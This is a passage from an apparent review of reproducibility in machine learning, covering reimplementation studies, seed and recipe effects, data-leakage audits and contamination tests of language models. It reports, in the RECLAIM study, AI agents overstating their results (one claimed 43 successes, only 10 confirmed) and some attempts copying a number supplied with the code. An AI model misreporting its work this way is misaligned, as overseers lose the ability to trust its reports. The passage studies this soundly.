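These results all come from one person's attempts. Raff failed with every paper that needed a cluster of computers and every paper on Bayesian methods or fairness, and warns that a lack of expertise in some topics may have contributed. But many of the attempts were for a software library that Raff was writing, and some of those methods were so well known that lecture notes could supply details missing from the papers. The 63.5% success rate is therefore at best a rough guide to how often another programmer would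 succeed with a typical paper.

### A conference asks for code

In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to get more of the missing details published. They asked for code with accepted papers, made authors fill in a checklist, and invited outsiders to check the results. Pineau and colleagues report that 74.4% of the accepted papers came with code, up from less than 50% the year before. Outsiders signed up to check 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports.

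Pineau and colleagues give no overall success rate because they found that most of the reports couldn't be reduced to a single score. They also acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. The checklist answers leave some doubt about how well authors measure chance variation. For 36% of submissions, the authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

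Code makes it much easier to reproduce a published result on the original data. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) reproduced 11 detectors of security flaws on their original data and used nine in further experiments. Most scores came within about 2 points of the published ones, though SySeVR's F1 fell from 90% to 86%. A separate data package lists the models the researchers failed to reproduce, so the 11 successes alone don't give a success rate.

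ReVeal's F1 fell the most, from 64% to 56%. Its authors confirmed that the reimplementation had fixed a data leakage error in their original version. The lower score was therefore more trustworthy, so a reimplementation that scores below the paper is not necessarily wrong.

For Devign, Steenhoek and colleagues had only the reimplementation by Chakraborty and colleagues, which had fallen well short of the original F1 of 73.3%. They list 57% as the paper's result and 59% as their own, but they count Devign and ReVeal as exceptions to the generally close match between their scores and the published ones. They reproduced the reimplementation, and the original 73.3% remains unexplained.

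### AI agents as reimplementers

Reimplementing a method takes a person days or weeks, so researchers have begun to give the job to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs on their own. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. From each paper, they chose one result that supports the main claim, in the reported version that needed the least computation. They decided in advance how close an agent had to come to the published figure. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on satellite images.

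Four agents each had one attempt at each paper, with enough computing time to run the experiment. Another language model graded each attempt from its logs and output files, because the agents' own reports were unreliable. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
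| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent with the best results in the first two rows, reproduced 12% of the papers without code. The difference between its 41% and its 12% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 41% and 27% could be. The rows also contain different papers, and papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons, so the table doesn't measure the effect of code alone.

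Salunkhe and colleagues also sorted the 400 attempts by what happened:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Got the published result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the result | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Tested the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
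| Could not install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the code | 9 |
| Not classified | 28 |

### The agents' share of the blame

Most of these failures look like the agents' fault. Only 76 of the 299 failures that the researchers classified had followed the method faithfully. (The 299 include one attempt that the grader passed, among the 38 listed under a wrong file or model.) The failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time available, so the agents usually stopped with plenty left. Even when the researchers had checked that authors had released everything, the best agent failed on most of the papers.

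The papers were partly at fault. In seven, a setting in the text differed from the one in the released files. Some of the 63 unchecked rewrites may also have gone wrong because the paper lacked a detail and the agent guessed badly. For the 76 faithful attempts, Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't separate the agents' mistakes from ordinary variation between seeds and computers. They did not have people attempt the same papers on the same machines, which would have helped distinguish the two.

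The success rates are therefore poor estimates of how many NeurIPS papers a competent team could reproduce. They are also little evidence of how well the best current agents would do, since the researchers left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of the cost.

Other experiments confirm that the outcome depends on the agent doing the reimplementation. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had agents recreate figures from papers with the original figure removed. They trained a fairly small model to direct a much larger one, GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. On new tasks, the pair scored 8% higher on average than GPT-5.5 alone. Both worked from the same papers with the same gaps, so the gain must have come from handling those gaps better. The agents had an hour per figure and often ran smaller versions of the experiments, and a language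 model did the scoring, so these results don't measure how often reimplementations would reproduce the exact published numbers.

In another project, 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from ICML 2026, another large conference. According to Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the aim was to cover the major claims of every paper. Abid reports results for 2,226 papers in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of them, but counted only 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Gaps in a paper can make such conflicts more likely, but they can't be the only cause of a failure when another team confirmed the same claim.

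### Problems that start before the first run

*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of gaps in what authors publish. An agent tried to rerun experiments from 40 papers in machine learning and the natural and social sciences. All the papers had released code, so the agent didn't have to rewrite any methods. Even so, 47% of the planned experiments stopped before running a command, most often because the released files didn't adequately explain how to run them.

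Of the experiments that did run, 38.5% passed. The rate depended on how much the agent had to rebuild:

| Kind of experiment | Passed |
|---|---|
| Training a model | 11.3% |
| Running a trained model | 39.0% |
| Repeating a statistical analysis | 48.9% |

*RECLAIM* shows a less clear drop in success when agents have to train the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse, but for each of the other three agents, the success rates with and without released weights differed by no more than nine percentage points. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable because Lin and colleagues count experiments, of which a paper has many, while Salunkhe and colleagues count papers. The agent in *PaperDoctor* also judged for itself whether a result was close enough.

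The 39.0% for running finished weights is harder to excuse than the 11.3% for training, because training involves chance, while finished weights run on the original test set should give almost exactly the published score. If they don't, either the agent made a mistake or the paper or the released files contain an error.

Sometimes a paper describes a different method from the one in its code. Lin and colleagues show a case where the paper describes reusing old examples at every tenth training step, but the code's default is every step. The paper's authors may have changed the default for their published runs. If they didn't, anyone who followed the paper would have built a different method from the one that produced the results.

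*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using social science papers. Agents given only each paper's text and data reproduced a large share of the published results, and many of the discrepancies arose because the text omitted details or described them vaguely. It proposes that authors check the text against the code before publication, since few papers have room for every detail.

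### What the training settings are worth

How much accuracy can a missing setting cost? Wightman and colleagues summarise a model's accuracy as

accuracy = f(A, T, N),

where A is the architecture, T is the training settings, and N is noise, including any luck from picking the best of many versions. To measure T, they kept the ResNet-50 architecture fixed and looked for better ways to train it on the same ImageNet images.

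| Training recipe | Epochs | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet paper | 90 | 75.3% | – | – |
| PyTorch | 90 | 76.1% | – | – |
| Short recipe | 100 | 78.1% | 66.1% | 12.0 |
| Medium recipe | 300 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 11.9 |
| Long recipe | 600 | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 |

The long training recipe beats the original by 5.1 points in accuracy. A better recipe raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about as much as on the old test set, so the gap between the two sets hardly changed. Worse training settings would therefore be a poor explanation for that gap.

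The effects of single changes are smaller. Wightman and colleagues started from the medium recipe, which scored 79.85% before rounding:

| Change to the medium recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.002 instead of 0.005 | 78.24% |
| The usual loss formula instead of theirs | 79.18% |
| No repeated augmentation (several altered copies of an image in one batch) | 79.57% |
| Slightly different strengths for two kinds of augmentation | 79.61% |

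Cropping the test images differently made almost no difference to this recipe. The researchers didn't test layer order, padding or initialisation in this way.

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added changes one at a time to a deeper network, ResNet-200. Better training alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%. One of these two changes, a set of four adjustments to how the network shrinks images, added 0.5 points. One of the four adjustments moves the skipping step from one filter to another, much as PyTorch's ResNet-50 does.

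The two largest gains from training were 1.3 points from label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain, and 1.5 points from lower weight decay, which shrinks the weights less at each step.

Some settings helped only in combination. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network began to memorise its training images. Longer training became useful once the researchers added methods that discourage memorising. One of these, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training, and it lowered accuracy until they reduced the weight decay. Someone who reimplements a model with all but one of its settings can therefore get lower accuracy than someone who uses an older, simpler recipe.

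The benefit of changing a single setting isn't very stable, either. Bello and colleagues gained only 0.2 points from the same cut in weight decay, with the same four methods for reducing overfitting, when they scored ResNet-200 on held-out training images instead of the official validation set.

Filling gaps in a paper's description with a training recipe that works well for another network can give lower accuracy than the paper reported. The short recipe was 2 points better than PyTorch's for ResNet-50. For ViT-B, which has a very different design, it gave 76.0%, compared with the published 81.8%. The short recipe uses smaller images and fewer epochs than the ViT-B recipe, and Wightman and colleagues warn that their recipes don't suit every architecture.

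### Differences between seeds and between software

Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The best run was 0.26 points above the average, so picking the best seed gained very little. On ImageNetV2 the standard deviation was 0.23 points, about as expected for a test set with a fifth as many images. The best seed on one test set wasn't the best on the other, which suggests that most of the best seed's advantage was luck.

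The runs became this similar only near the end of training. At epoch 100 of 300, when the learning rate was still high, two runs could differ by up to 10 points. Somebody who stops training early or lowers the learning rate on a different schedule could report a much lower accuracy even if every other setting is correct.

Random seeds matter far more on smaller and harder tasks. Steenhoek and colleagues trained nine vulnerability detectors with three seeds each on a dataset of 27,318 functions. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds averaged 2.9 points and reached 7.3 for one detector, though three runs give only a rough estimate. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, a team that tried ten seeds and published the best would report an F1 about 4.5 points above that of a typical run. A second team that reimplemented the model carefully and reported its average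 F1 would then appear to have failed.

Individual answers also change more than the average score suggests. For 34.9% of the test functions, a detector's answer depended on the seed. A programmer who retrained the same detector could get about the same F1 but quite a different list of suspected flaws.

Software can change a result even when the seed stays the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digit, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. Over thousands of training steps, these tiny differences can grow. A new version of a library may also change default settings that a program relies on. The ResNet studies didn't compare software versions, so they don't show how large these effects are on ImageNet. In reinforcement learning, the differences between programs can be large. Liao and colleagues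 describe one codebase that earned four times the reward of another with the same algorithm.

### Older methods that catch up

A new method often looks better than an old one because its inventors spent more effort training it. They tune their own method for months and copy the old method's score from an earlier paper. Pineau and colleagues cite two studies, one of image generators and one of language models, in which new methods were often no better than earlier ones after a more thorough search for settings.

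One architecture's lead over another can depend on how both were trained. With their usual training recipes, a newer architecture called RegNetY-4GF scored 79.4% and ResNet-50 scored 76.1%, a lead of 3.3 points. When Wightman and colleagues trained both with the long recipe, RegNetY-4GF scored 81.5% and ResNet-50 scored 80.4%, which reduced the lead by two-thirds. SE-ResNet-50, which adds an extra component to ResNet-50, went from 0.6 points ahead of ResNet-50 to 0.4 points behind it.

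The comparison with the long recipe isn't quite fair either, because the researchers designed that recipe for ResNet-50. To see how much the choice of recipe matters, they tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a network of similar size but very different design, and trained both networks with each recipe.

| Test set | Recipe | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
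| ImageNet | Tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | Tuned for ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | Tuned for DeiT-S | 67.9% | 69.2% |

On the original ImageNet test set, each network is more accurate than the other when both are trained with the recipe designed for it. The fairest comparison trains each network with its best recipe, and DeiT-S then leads by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.3 points on ImageNetV2.

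Unequal tuning can look like a failure to generalise. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beats an old one by 3 points, but a hospital retrains both on its own data with equal care and finds no difference. The new method may have been tuned more carefully than the old one in the paper, in which case equal tuning would have removed its advantage on the original data too. The hospital could wrongly conclude that the advantage was real but doesn't carry over to its patients.

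### When a missing detail can explain a collapse

The effects of training choices are mostly smaller than the drops that researchers have measured on new data:

| What changed | Typical size in points |
|---|---|
| Seed, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.1 (standard deviation) |
| Seed, vulnerability detectors | 2.9 of F1 (standard deviation) |
| One training setting, ResNet-50 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Whole training recipe, ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 | 3 to 5 |
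| A recipe that doesn't suit the network, ViT-B | 6 |
| ImageNetV2 instead of the original images | 12 |
| Pneumonia X-rays from other countries | 18 |
| Eye photographs from another dataset, glaucoma | 30 |

In the last three rows, researchers scored the same trained models on both kinds of data, so missing training settings can't explain the drops. Only details of how the model is run could matter, such as how the program resizes and rescales the images. An error in these details would usually lower the score on the original test set too, where it is easy to spot.

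If a team has retrained the model, a missing setting could easily lower its accuracy by 2 or 3 points, and a poor recipe by 5 or 6. The drop could be much larger if training failed, for instance because the starting weights or the learning rate were badly wrong. Wightman and colleagues had trouble getting ResNet-50 to learn at all when they combined their loss formula with the standard training algorithm. But a network that has failed to learn also does badly on its own training examples, so failed training can't be the reason when a network does well on those and on held-out examples from the same source but very badly on data from elsewhere.

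Matching the published accuracy on the original test set is good evidence that a reimplementation is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new data. Among the tumour-detecting networks that Miller and colleagues tested, those with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. A detail that makes no visible difference to the published score could therefore greatly affect accuracy at another hospital. If a reimplementation matches the published accuracy but does poorly on new data, the published model might have done better, and finding out would require testing its original weights on that data.

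## Audits of papers for data leakage

Data leakage has made some published accuracies too high even for new cases from the paper's own data source. One example is the published F1 of ReVeal, a detector of security flaws. Researchers auditing other people's papers have found hundreds of leaks, and correcting them has sometimes lowered the reported score by a third.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays, and 600 of them have a near-copy in the training data because the hospital saved the same pictures twice. The model has memorized those and gets all 600 right. It gets 280 of the other 400 right, or 70%. The published accuracy is (600 + 280)/1,000 = 88%, but accuracy on new X-rays from the same scanner and the same kinds of patient will be about 70%.

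In general, if a share q of the test cases have a copy in training, and the model's accuracy is m on those and a on truly new cases, then

reported accuracy = q × m + (1 − q) × a,

and the leak adds q × (m − a), here 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. Another hospital that measured 70% might well blame its own scanner or patients. In the identity of Recht and colleagues, though, the distribution gap D − D′ is zero, and the whole drop belongs to the original measurement, S − D. A share of 60% isn't far-fetched, since duplicates made up even more of VulDeePecker's original data.

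### How test information gets into training

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leaks into eight types. Most of them come down to one of these mistakes:

- No separate test set: the developers score the model on its own training examples. A program that merely stored those examples would score 100%.
- Preparing all the data together: before splitting the data, the developers fill in missing values, copy rare cases to balance the classes, or pick the most useful input variables (feature selection). Copying before the split, for example, can put the same case on both sides.
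- Near-duplicates: the same picture or record appears in both the training and the test set, often because someone merged two collections that overlapped.
- One person on both sides: the developers split scans, cells or recordings at random instead of splitting people. *MalariaNet* describes a standard malaria dataset with 27,558 blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Researchers usually split it by cell, although every filename includes the slide's identifier.
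- Features that encode the outcome: one model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- Data from the future: the training set contains cases from after the test period, which nobody could have had when making the prediction.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count testing a model on unrepresentative cases as leakage, as in an autism study that left out borderline patients. Many researchers would call this mismatch a form of distribution shift.

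Feature selection is the least obvious form of leakage on the list. A dataset might have 100 patients and 10,000 gene measurements, none related to their disease. By chance, a measurement's correlation with the diagnosis will typically be about 0.1 away from zero, and the most extreme of the 10,000 will be about 0.4 away. If the developers use all 100 patients to select the measurements with the most extreme correlations, those correlations will also hold in the test patients, because their data were used in the selection. The model will then seem to predict the disease, even though the measurements contain no information about it.

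Splitting one person's recordings is harmful because a network can recognise the person and recall the diagnosis. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* demonstrates this with brain recordings from people with and without depression. A simple model had an AUC of 0.9996 when segments from one person could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.939 when they could not. The researchers then trained another model only to name the person, without showing it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of whoever it named. This gave a perfect AUC of 1.000 for depression. (The EEG experiments that showed each kind of object in one block had a related fault, with the block in place of the person.)

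### How much a leak adds

The average effect varies a great deal between forms of leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* ran the same models with and without each leak on tables of numbers and categories:

| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the data, or similar steps, before the split | at most 0.005 |
| Feature selection before the split, with many features for the number of cases | 0.018 |
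| Training on later data, where the data really change over time | 0.023 |
| Duplicates, in the most extreme settings | over 0.07 |

Rescaling, which textbooks warn about most, had little effect in these experiments. The effect of duplicates, at 10% of the data, was weakest for naive Bayes, a simple method that can't memorize individual cases, and strongest for decision trees, which can. A leak can therefore make a flexible model look better than a simple one when it isn't. The experiments didn't cover images or text.

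Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested a leak that replaces each category with the average label of its members, including test cases. The leak raised AUC by almost 0.10 on one dataset but not at all on another, where the model was close to perfect without the leak.

Results for medical data are just as uneven. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, copying cases, selecting features and altering images before splitting the data raised F1 by 71% for predicting whether a head or neck cancer would return, but by only 5% for predicting survival. Splitting the data by patient lowered the AUC of two leukaemia models by just 0.04 in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026). The drop was much larger in *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals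 for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, where standard methods scored 96 to 100% on an averaged F1 but lost 28 to 59 points when tested on people who were not in the training data.

Sometimes a leak makes no visible difference to the score. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* reports that 18 of its 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training set. Removing those notes raised F1 slightly, by an amount well within chance. By the formula for duplicates, a leak that touches 8% of the test cases can't add much even if the model gets all of them right, which may explain the result.

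### A list of 648 papers

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for publications in which researchers document errors in their own fields' use of machine learning, and added up the affected papers rather than checking the papers themselves. In their 2023 article, they counted 294 papers from 17 fields, based on 22 such publications. They also keep a list online, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its latest version, from May 2024, has 648 papers from 30 fields, based on 41 publications.

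The count depends on the definition of leakage. An earlier version of the article, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), counted more papers with leakage, 329, from fewer publications. It included every paper in a review of COVID-19 imaging, while the running list includes only 16 of them.

Twenty of the 41 publications state how many papers they examined. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. People tend to audit a field when they already suspect a problem, and an audit that found nothing would not be on the list, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all machine-learning papers with a leak. The share also ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging, so the overall percentage depends heavily on which fields people happened to audit.

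There is also a bias toward undercounting, because most of the audits relied on the text of the papers, and many leaks are visible only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reasonably call their count of affected papers a lower bound, but nobody has checked the code of a random sample of papers to find the rate. Their list also doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong, because some leaks have almost no effect.

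Even papers in leading journals can contain leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its leak.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of papers on predicting civil war for leaks. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that made such predictions, used a separate test set, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leaks, and only those four claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older method that gives each input a single weight. The complex models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks.

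The table shows each paper's best complex model and the logistic regression that did best after the correction. The scores are AUCs except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
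| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

Muchlinski and colleagues had a test set with more than 95% of its values missing. They filled the gaps with a program that used the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war broke out. The program therefore filled in different typical values of, say, agricultural exports for countries at peace and countries at war. This leak helped a collection of decision trees more than logistic regression, because the trees can learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values, while logistic regression can only learn that more exports make war more likely or less likely.

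Kapoor and Narayanan tested this explanation on artificial data. They drew the values of a single input from two overlapping bell curves, one for war and one for peace, spaced so that the best possible cutoff is right 69% of the time. They then deleted some of the values and filled them in by the same method. The more values they replaced, the higher the measured accuracy.

This program probably had a different effect from rescaling because, unlike rescaling, it used the labels and generated nearly the whole test set. That would explain why the result looks inconsistent with the finding that preparing all the data together adds at most 0.005 to AUC.

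Colaresi and Mahmood reused the filled-in data, as did Wang, so three of the four failures have a common origin. Wang's paper was a critique of the 2016 one, but neither it nor another published critique identified the leak. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake. Their inputs included other researchers' counts of ongoing civil wars, which nearly reveal the answer. After the correction, their best complex model did no better than predicting that each country would stay at war or at peace as in the year before, which is right 97.5% of the time.

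The corrected scores also have weaknesses. The 2016 test set contains only 19 outbreaks of war, too few to distinguish an AUC of 0.64 from one of 0.68, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend testing on data with 95% of the values missing. Even so, the large advantage originally claimed disappears in all four papers after correction.

### COVID-19 scans

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every model that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, of which 319 were relevant. They excluded 258 of those because the descriptions were too incomplete to reproduce the models. They examined the remaining 61 closely and judged none fit for clinical use.

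Not all of this was leakage. Many datasets were small, and 29 of the 37 papers on neural networks alone had no test on outside data. Still, several faults could have raised the published accuracies:

- Sixteen papers took their comparison X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could do well by telling adults from children.
- Some public datasets combined older ones under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call them "Frankenstein" datasets. One of them merged several collections without its makers realising that one already contained another, so developers could train and test on the same images without knowing it.
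- One paper reported a test on outside data, but the outside dataset included both of the datasets that its developers had used for training.

Roberts and colleagues didn't rerun the models, so their review doesn't measure how far accuracy would fall. It does show that a test described as "external" may still overlap with the training data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found the same problem in tests of models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Several developers had presented a benchmark as an outside test although all of its cases overlapped with their training data. On another benchmark, one model was 3 to 8 points more accurate on cases that overlapped than on those that didn't.

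### Schizophrenia from brain recordings

In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) screened 95 papers containing 119 separate evaluations. Seventy-four evaluations had a leak, either because segments from one person appeared in both the training and test data or because the developers selected features using all the data. Twenty-five had neither problem, and the descriptions of the other 20 were too vague to tell. The median accuracy was 97% with a leak and 86% without.

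Those medians come from different studies, which could differ in other ways. Racz and Csukly therefore trained three kinds of model on three public datasets, first splitting the segments at random and then keeping each person's segments together. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Recordings from | People | Image network | Decision trees | Network pretrained on other EEG data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
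| Moscow | 84 | 85.3% → 81.3% | 95.4% → 82.3% | 96.4% → 83.5% |
| Warsaw | 28 | 86.3% → 58.1% | 97.5% → 64.7% | 98.3% → 73.1% |
| Budapest | 77 | 80.5% → 67.7% | 94.4% → 64.9% | 88.8% → 59.4% |

All the drops are too large to be explained by chance, except the image network's 4-point drop on the Moscow recordings. With the leak, every method did best on the Warsaw recordings, which have the fewest people. This is probably because each person there contributed 12 minutes, compared with one minute in Moscow and less than two in Budapest, which gave the models more data to learn what each person's EEG looks like. With only 28 people, the corrected 58.1% can't be distinguished from guessing.

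Racz and Csukly tested leaky feature selection separately, using a single set of averaged measurements per person. Choosing the ten best features on all the data, including the test data, raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 points. The same mistake made almost no difference in the decision trees, where they kept half of several hundred features. When only a few features are chosen from many, the chosen ones are more likely to look useful by chance.

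The auditors used standard settings without tuning them, so a careful team could probably beat the corrected accuracies. They also built their own versions of common methods instead of rerunning the published models, so their table can't be used to correct any particular paper. However, six of the audited papers reported results for both ways of splitting the data, and their average accuracy fell from 99% with leakage to 88% without it.

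A corrected split only gives the accuracy for new people recorded in the same way at the same place. None of the 95 papers reported training on one dataset and testing on another, so accuracy at another clinic could fall because of distribution shift as well as leakage.

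## Language models retested on new and altered questions

Language models learn to predict text from a large part of the public internet. If a model does worse on new questions, one of the main suspected causes is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. Outsiders can seldom check for this form of data leakage because developers rarely publish what the training text contained.

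It is also unclear what counts as new data. A question can be missing from the training data even though its solution appears there, in a forum thread or in similar practice problems written by another model. Developers often delete copies of test questions from their training text, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, pieces of solutions and synthetic examples can survive the search. The term "in-distribution" also loses most of its meaning, because nobody can describe the process that produced a large part of the internet as one can for X-rays from one hospital. Researchers therefore ask more narrowly whether a model does as well on questions it can't have seen as on similar published ones.

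### New questions to match an old test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of the first 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check. The researchers also discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

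ImageNetV2 had shown that a new test can be harder than the original even when the two are carefully matched, so it matters whether the new problems here were as easy as the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

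Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both sets. At accuracies near 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points between test sets of this size, so the largest drops are real, but a 2-point drop in a single model may not be.

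Contamination explains only part of this. Models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model had among the largest drops despite assigning the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about solution steps, which may have taught it the style of the test without the questions. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few of the test questions, had almost no drop.

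A model that has seen the test may still show no drop on new questions if it can solve school arithmetic anyway. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for contamination to raise their scores.

### Old questions with new names and numbers

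Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also created a set called GSM-NoOp by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

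| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the language models of the time couldn't genuinely reason and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this, because an accuracy of 87% on 100 questions is uncertain by almost 7 points either way, and GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models and compared each question with its own variants. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount for only eight models. The new versions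 also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. After allowing for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant.

A test with 100 questions can easily miss a real drop, so the other 12 models may also have lost some accuracy. In the original study, 21 of 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, which seems unlikely to be chance. But every model answered the same 100 questions, and if those happened to have easy numbers, nearly all the models would do worse on the variants even without having memorised anything.

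The drops in accuracy after adding an irrelevant clause are far too large to be due to chance, but their cause is less clear. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the test whose control was harmless filler of the same length as the misleading clause. Filler without digits made no measurable difference. When the models wrote out their reasoning, filler with the same number as the misleading clause lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while the misleading clause lowered it by about 10. So about half of the drop came from the extra number itself, and the rest from wording that suggested using it. The 10-point drop is much smaller than those in the table, but the clauses were different, so this alone doesn't show that models have improved.

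Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on newer models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult US mathematics contest for school students, and disguised the text without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the words or wrote the problem in a zigzag across several lines. They always explained the rule to the model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54% and a loss of 100% on some disguises.

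Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems, so its lower score is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. The open-weight models' drops in accuracy are also a poor guide to how they would perform in ordinary use, because few people write questions in a zigzag pattern. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well that they probably didn't depend on the exact wording of the published problems.

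### Questions published after training ended

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems. Each problem has a date, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. The first tests showed signs of contamination and of overfitting to HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programs. Lu and Lagaisse used dates the same way in their test on security flaws.

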